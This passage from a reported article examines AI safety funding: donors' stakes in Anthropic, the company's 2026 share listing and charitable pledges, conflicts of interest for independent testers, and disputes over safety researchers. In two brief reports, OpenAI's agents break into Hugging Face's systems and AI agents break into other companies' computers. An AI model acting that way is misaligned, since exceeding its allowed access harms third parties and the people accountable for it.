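Much of the difference is due to higher costs. A postdoctoral researcher at Oxford cost about $100,000 a year in 2011, whereas a safety researcher at a leading AI company cost about $600,000 in 2023. Resolution's basic grant would have paid for 1,080 years of work at the Oxford rate, but it pays for only 180 at the AI company rate, before any spending on computing time. Irving has to hire people whom AI companies also want and test ideas on large models, while Bostrom mostly needed office space.

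No philosophy faculty can stop Resolution from hiring, but it has so far depended on a single funder, Coefficient Giving. It hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has results.

### How safety donors came to own AI companies

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. They needed investors who shared that concern, and most such people were already giving money to AI safety. Tallinn led the company's $124 million first investment round. Moskovitz, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which later became Macroscopic, also invested. The people behind three of the funders in the table above were among Anthropic's first outside owners.

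Sam Bankman-Fried's companies invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2022. After FTX collapsed, its estate sold the stake for about $1.3 billion. By late 2026 the same shares would have been worth many times more.

*Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) puts Anthropic's value in the spring of 2023 at $4.1 billion. When the company sold shares to the public in November 2026, investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Even a small early stake was then worth enough to change the finances of a field that had spent $9 million a year.

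Moskovitz seems uncomfortable about this. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a *New York Times* report that Moskovitz attended Anthropic's board meetings as a non-voting observer. In early 2025 he and Tuna transferred their shares to a nonprofit, which their spokesman declined to name, so that they would not profit personally. Moskovitz told the newspaper that they had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

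The transfer removes his personal gain, but some conflict of interest remains, because if the nonprofit gives its money away, the charities it supports will receive more when Anthropic's shares rise. Some of those charities may have nothing to do with AI. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced that future proceeds from some of Coefficient Giving's investments would pay for mosquito nets.

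### The listing

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported that the offering raised $93.5 billion. It was the largest share offering in history. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price.

The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading. By 23 November the price had fallen to $87.64, according to Canelakes (2026) in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. On 28 November, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company's total value had fallen from $1.76 trillion towards $1 trillion, but gave no share price.

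Four separate promises could turn these shares into donations.

| Promise | Value | When money could start to move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74bn at $87.64 a share | No timetable |
| Shares pledged by staff | About $23bn at $95 | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's matching gifts | About $53bn at $95 | As staff make their gifts |
| 80 per cent of the co-founders' shares | $112bn at $83 | Partly from about May 2027; the rest by November 2027 |

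Anthropic has put 5 per cent of its shares into the Public Benefit Fund, a company it owns outright. Its board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half. If the rise is measured from the $83 offer price, the board could make the next addition at $124.50 a share. Anthropic hasn't yet said who will run the fund or how they will choose recipients.

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the matching programme. The company gives three shares for each one given by a longer-serving employee, and one for each given by newer staff. If a longer-serving employee gives 1,000 shares, charities receive 4,000, worth about $350,000 at $87.64 a share. The expected matches total 2.3 times the staff pledges. If those are the only two rates, longer-serving employees must have made about two-thirds of the pledges by value.

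Each new matching share also reduces other shareholders' portion of the company. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that, before the listing, the company had shown prospective investors an accounting charge for the matching shares.

Anthropic's seven co-founders promised 80 per cent of their wealth in January 2026, when Amodei published an essay warning of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". *Forbes* then estimated that each had $3.7 billion, which made the promise worth about $21 billion. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each holds about 240 million shares. At $83 a share, the seven holdings are worth $139 billion and the pledge $112 billion, about five times its value ten months earlier. But the founders have no legal duty to give anything, and Anthropic's prospectus calls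 the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of what they intend.

### What has actually moved

Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until the spring, and the co-founders must wait longer. They can also put shares into donor-advised funds. A charity owns whatever is put into such a fund, but the donor may wait years before recommending grants from it. The donor can therefore get a tax deduction long before any working charity receives the gift.

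Anthropic had already let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, and existing shareholders received about $2 billion in the November offering. Nobody has published how much of this went to charity. *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* (Fore, 2026) describes the clearest example of AI workers giving together. The gifts followed a popular podcast and were meant to improve the lives of chickens, pigs and other farm animals.

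Anthropic itself has promised $200 million to study and respond to AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a program that places young workers in nonprofits, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. None of this money is for checking whether Anthropic's models are safe. The first $500,000 of the $50 million went to groups such as a food bank and a winter shelter.

The expectation of more donors has already affected how much larger sums are spent. In late November Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to the charities that GiveWell recommends to $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, explains that Coefficient Giving is spending faster because it expects other funders to arrive. If a cause will soon have plenty of money, a dollar does more good now than later. But this argument depends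 on the new money arriving. Someone who spends reserves because of a revocable pledge takes a risk like the one that hurt many recipients of FTX grants, even though Anthropic, unlike FTX, earns its money from a real product.

Global health will receive about 28 times as much from Coefficient Giving as Resolution will. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that charities for the poor and for wild animals are preparing for donations from the same people. AI safety groups can't assume that donors who made their money from AI will give most of it to AI safety.

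### When the judges depend on the share price

Stan argued in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (September 2026) that independent scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on how much those companies were worth. Stan's example was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI asked to help investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Redwood had a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, whose founders had invested in OpenAI's main rival.

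Redwood's grant alone doesn't prove the point, since Moskovitz was already rich from Facebook. The conflict will become more serious if money from Anthropic's shares replaces older fortunes. Suppose a group that tests AI models gets 60 per cent of its $10 million budget from people whose wealth is in one company's shares. If the shares fall by 40 per cent and those people cut their gifts in proportion, the group loses $2.4 million. So its staff would have a reason to hope that their findings don't frighten investors. They might also be tempted to judge the company's rivals too harshly.

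Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei and now works at Anthropic, has acknowledged part of the difficulty. He led the latest revision of the company's safety policy, which requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes him as saying that Anthropic's staff "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits best suited to act as reviewers. A reviewer with no shares could therefore meet the requirement and still depend on donations from people who own them.

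Critics expect the donors to favour safety work that makes Anthropic look responsible, such as testing and technical research, over campaigns to stop the company. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, says Coefficient Giving has refused to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. The refusal alone doesn't prove this, because a funder may also refuse if it thinks protests don't work.

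The best evidence against simple bias is that two of Anthropic's early investors have supported work that could cost them money. Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million although MIRI wants a treaty that would destroy most of Anthropic's value, and he has publicly told the company to slow down. Tallinn's priorities for SFF include legal liability for AI developers, speed limits on AI, and off-switches. But both men were rich before Anthropic existed. An employee whose whole fortune is in the company may find it harder to fund its opponents, and the people who run a small charity may soften a report without anyone asking them to.

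METR, which measures what AI systems can do, refuses money from AI companies, their executives, and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It told *Transformer* that it has usually been stricter in practice. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in the field, accepts money from large AI companies. MIRI, the Center for AI Safety and the research group FAR AI had no published policy on gifts from those companies' employees. *Transformer* disclosed its own conflict of interest, as its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

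A group that refuses money protects its independence but has fewer donors to pay for its work. It would be simpler for donors to sell their shares as soon as the rules allow, put the proceeds into a mixed portfolio, and promise a testing group several years of income at once. The group would then lose nothing if it published bad news about Anthropic. But donors who expect the shares to keep rising will be reluctant to sell, and until they do, the recipients' funding will depend on the share price.

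Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who has criticised effective altruism, thinks only industry-wide rules can resist the industry's competitive pressures. For example, a government could charge every large developer a fee and let a public body choose the testers. Coefficient Giving has also asked for more funders, partly to correct its own "blind spots". New donors would help less if they all worked at one company and shared its view of the risk.

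### Safety researchers on company payrolls

AI companies' own researchers know the most about the companies' systems, but their employers decide what they may tell anyone else. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

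The three dispute this. They told the Associated Press that OpenAI had put its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to inform an outside tester may still send a document that the rules forbid, and an employer may enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it. Outsiders can't judge between the accounts because neither the messages to METR nor OpenAI's treatment of similar breaches by other staff is public. Either way, METR's refusal to take company money is of limited use if employees are afraid to answer its questions.

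Owning shares can also discourage employees from criticising their company. In 2024 former OpenAI employees learned that, under the company's leaving documents, they could lose their vested shares unless they promised not to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost his family about 85 per cent of its wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists reported it.

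Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that both Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he joined more than 100 protesters outside the company's San Francisco headquarters. They wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction.

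Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Anthropic responded that it wants to start "a race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be careful. Speaking to CNBC, Amodei compared the company's pace to driving. He said it had been going 60 miles an hour before the AI speed-up and could now go 200, but had chosen 90 and was using the difference to do the work properly. Even by his account, Anthropic is moving faster than before.

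### Did donors manufacture the fear?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, says the warnings are commercially motivated. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He argues that frightened politicians will pass complicated rules that a rich company can afford to follow and its smaller rivals can't. He used the phrase "regulatory capture" again after Amodei proposed new legislation in November 2026.

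The theory fits some policies better than others. A licence that costs $20 million a year could ruin a start-up, but Anthropic could easily afford it. A treaty that stopped all work on superintelligence would hurt Anthropic most, because it has some of the most advanced systems and investors have just paid for its growth. The theory is therefore a reason to examine Anthropic's own proposals closely, but it can't explain why Moskovitz would pay MIRI to campaign for a ban.

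Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, blames donors more than companies for fears about AI. In October 2026 she published a map of the money behind organisations that warn about AI, with a total of $2.879 billion. The map is useful because it traces grants that few journalists had followed. But the total combines money already paid with money that funders are only expected to give, which can't have caused fears that people already had. It also depends heavily on how much future giving is assumed, since the Anthropic co-founders' revocable pledge alone is worth nearly 40 times as much.

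Much of the field's spending also has little to do with public opinion. Resolution's grant pays for technical research, and few voters will read the results. Outreach usually costs much less. MIRI campaigns harder than most groups, and its 2026 outreach budget was about a fiftieth of Resolution's grant.

Donors paid for some of the persuasion and have said so. Coefficient Giving funds journalism about AI, and Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a political group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Readers and voters have good reason to want to know this. But to show that the spending created the fear, Weiss-Blatt would need evidence that opinions changed where the money went and stayed the same elsewhere. Some of what people have heard about AI required no grants, including warnings from company leaders and reports of AI agents breaking into other companies'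 computers.

The rest of the AI industry has put more money into politics. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes strict state laws on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million promised by backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Meta, the owner of Facebook, put another $65 million into its own committees. Together these sums are nearly five times what Anthropic gave Public First Action. One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, a New York politician who had sponsored an AI safety law and whom Public First Action supported. Both sides of that contest got much of their money from people who had become rich from AI.
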